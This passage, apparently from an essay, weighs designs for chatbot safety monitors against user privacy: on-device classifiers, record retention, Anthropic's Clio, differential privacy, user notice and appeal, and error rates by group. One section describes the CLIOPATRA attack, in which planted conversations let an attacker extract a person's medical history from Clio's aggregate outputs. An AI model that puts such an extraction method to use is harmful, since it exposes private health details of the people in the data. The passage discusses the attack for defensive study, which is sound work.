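A company can limit the harm of a wrong inference by not storing it. One way is to run the classifier on the user's own phone or computer and send nothing back. This suits signals that the chatbot doesn't need, such as typing rhythm or a tremor in the voice. A phone could detect signs of distress and display a crisis line without the company learning anything. This approach protects words much less, because the most capable chatbots run on the company's servers and have to receive a message to answer it. Users could also switch off or alter software on their own devices, so on-device monitoring would be useless against a determined attacker.

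Another way is to delete records sooner. If the record of the late-night writer's anger were deleted after a day, it couldn't change how the chatbot interpreted her question about office doors a week later. Akpinar and colleagues recommend encrypting detection results, restricting access to them and keeping them only as long as the monitoring requires. But a system that deletes its records after a day can't detect a pattern that builds over months, and California's record-keeping rule for children's chats limits how soon a company can delete them.

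For many purposes, a company doesn't need to know about individuals. Anthropic's system Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, produces statistics about groups of conversations without anyone reading them. As *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains, a model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details, and software groups similar summaries. The system discards groups with too few people. Another model describes each remaining group, again without private details, and a final check removes any description that still contains them.

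Clio correctly categorised 94% of 19,476 invented conversations whose topics the researchers knew, compared with 5% for guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, no group description contained private information.

Researchers can also use Clio to study feelings. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups study roughly 250,000 conversations each, without access to the chats themselves. An Oxford team looked at how people feel while using Claude. Its early results suggest that users tend to push back when Claude refuses or disagrees, and are more positive when it is warm. A company can learn this way that its refusals upset people, without keeping a file on any of them.

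Those results should be interpreted cautiously. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says that the published accuracy figures cover conversation topics but not users' emotional states, which the original study did not validate. It also warns that group descriptions can "assume the worst". Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford results because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading answers. The privacy protections prevent anyone from checking for such errors against the original conversations.

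The strength of Clio's privacy protection is disputed. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio, which they had filled with real public chats and invented medical ones. An attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could plant conversations in the system and extract the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases. The extracted answers were almost always right.

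Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, because the attacker would have to plant chats without knowing when a study would take place or what it would examine. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the published results and failed. But under Anthropic's rules, the test covered only outsiders working from published data. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, and people they know, may learn a study's details in advance. Anthropic is probably right that few people would attempt such an attack, though a public figure has more reason to worry than most.

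The attack's designers want companies to use *differential privacy*, a mathematical guarantee. It adds carefully measured randomness, so that the results come out almost the same whether or not they include any one conversation. For every possible set of results,

P(results with her chat) ≤ e^ε × P(results without her chat) + δ

where the company chooses small values for ε and δ. If ε is 0.1 and δ is practically zero, including the late-night writer's conversation can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. Someone who reads the results can therefore learn very little about her from them.

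*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google system that summarises chatbot conversations with this guarantee. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes how Google has since used it to learn what people ask its image generator for, without looking at their conversations or pictures. One of Urania's creators, Peter Kairouz, also worked on the attack on Clio, so he isn't a neutral judge of the two systems, but the guarantee doesn't depend on who recommends it.

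The same mathematics makes such statistics useless for finding an attacker. If one conversation can hardly change the results, they can't reveal that one person is planning a shooting. Clio's protections are less strict. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts that were generating spam, then banned them. Banning spam accounts doesn't hurt vulnerable people, but the case shows that a company can also use a statistical tool for enforcement if its rules allow it.

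### Checks on the monitor

A company will make mistakes whichever design it chooses. The people it misjudges are the most likely to notice them, but they can't object to a decision they don't know about. With Trusted Contact, OpenAI notifies users before a human review, and it could also tell them about other reviews that end without action. Learning that a member of staff read part of a conversation and found no problem would be unsettling, but so is wondering whether someone has read it.

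Notifying users is harder when the company suspects violence, because it might warn an attacker or lead them to destroy evidence. The company could wait to notify the user until the police say it is safe, and do so promptly whenever a reviewer dismisses the case.

An appeal can restore a closed account, but it can't undo a police visit or an alert that a mother has already read. For Trusted Contact, OpenAI describes no way to contest an alert before it goes out. Adding one would be risky because a woman who says she was quoting a song may be telling the truth or may be trying to avoid help, and a reviewer could misjudge her either way. But the reviewer could at least read her explanation before deciding whether to send the alert.

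Clinicians would be better than general moderators at distinguishing despair from an immediate crisis. OpenAI consulted a network of more than 260 doctors when it designed Trusted Contact, but describes the people who review cases only as "specially trained". Clinical training helps less in predicting violence, and clinicians are expensive, so it makes sense to have them review suicide cases first.

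The most useful check would be to publish error rates for different groups of users. For rare dangers such as planned attacks, a company could do this without establishing who was innocent. Almost everyone in any large group is harmless, so the share of the group that a screen flags is almost exactly the screen's false positive rate for that group. The company would only need to compare how often it flags, say, people who write in African American Vernacular English and people who don't.

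The samples would have to be large. Suppose a screen wrongly flags 0.1% of one group and 0.28% of another, the same ratio that Dorn and colleagues found for GPT-4o-mini's mistakes about anger. Among 1,000 people from each group, it would wrongly flag about one person in the first and three in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. Among 100,000 from each, it would wrongly flag about 100 and 280. OpenAI has enough users to test samples this large, and could put the results in its planned safety report.

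Knowing who belongs to which group is harder. A company could estimate dialect from the writing, as Dorn and colleagues did, or ask volunteers, but asking everyone about their race or disabilities would create another sensitive record. Aggregate tools could also help. Tamkin and colleagues used one, Clio, to find kinds of conversation that Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged too often or too rarely.

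### A distressed user and a calm attacker

The late-night writer is angry and exhausted but harmless. By contrast, a hypothetical man planning to attack a former colleague is perfectly calm. Over two weeks, he politely asks a chatbot when warehouses like his old one change shifts, where the colleague lives, and how to get past a particular lock. The table compares what would probably happen to each user under a monitor that becomes more suspicious of people who sound upset, and under the alternatives.

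| Design | Late-night writer | Calm attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Mood-based monitor | A colder refusal, and perhaps a flag that affects later chats | No extra suspicion |
| Judge the request and the plan | No help with the break-in, but useful alternatives | No help with the address or the lock, and no flag unless he reveals a plan |
| Watch the chatbot's replies | Nothing, unless the chatbot helps her into the account | Nothing, unless the chatbot gives him the address |
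| Respond in the conversation | A question about the account, and perhaps about her sleep | A question, to which he can lie |
| Separate help from suspicion | Her distress can't count against her | No change |
| Trusted contact | No alert, because she hasn't mentioned suicide | No alert |
| Keep less data | Her anger disappears before her next question | His earlier questions may disappear too |
| Notice, appeal and published errors | A chance to explain herself if the company flags her | A possible warning that someone has noticed him |

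Every alternative that affects the writer leaves her better off than the mood-based monitor does. Most of the alternatives don't help the attacker, whom the mood-based monitor would have missed anyway. Short retention and prompt notice do help him, but a company could reduce both problems by deleting records of moods sooner than records of requests and by delaying notice in serious cases.

A monitor that looked only at requests and plans might miss an attacker who was visibly furious but vague about what he meant to do, while a mood-based monitor might flag him. Some attackers are like that, so ignoring mood could occasionally lead to a death. It would also avoid flagging a very large number of angry people who were never going to hurt anyone.

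To catch the calm man, a company would have to connect his three questions by the colleague and workplace they have in common. That would mean keeping, for at least two weeks, a record of what people ask about, including process servers, worried relatives and crime novelists. This would be a real intrusion, and the company would have to justify it separately.
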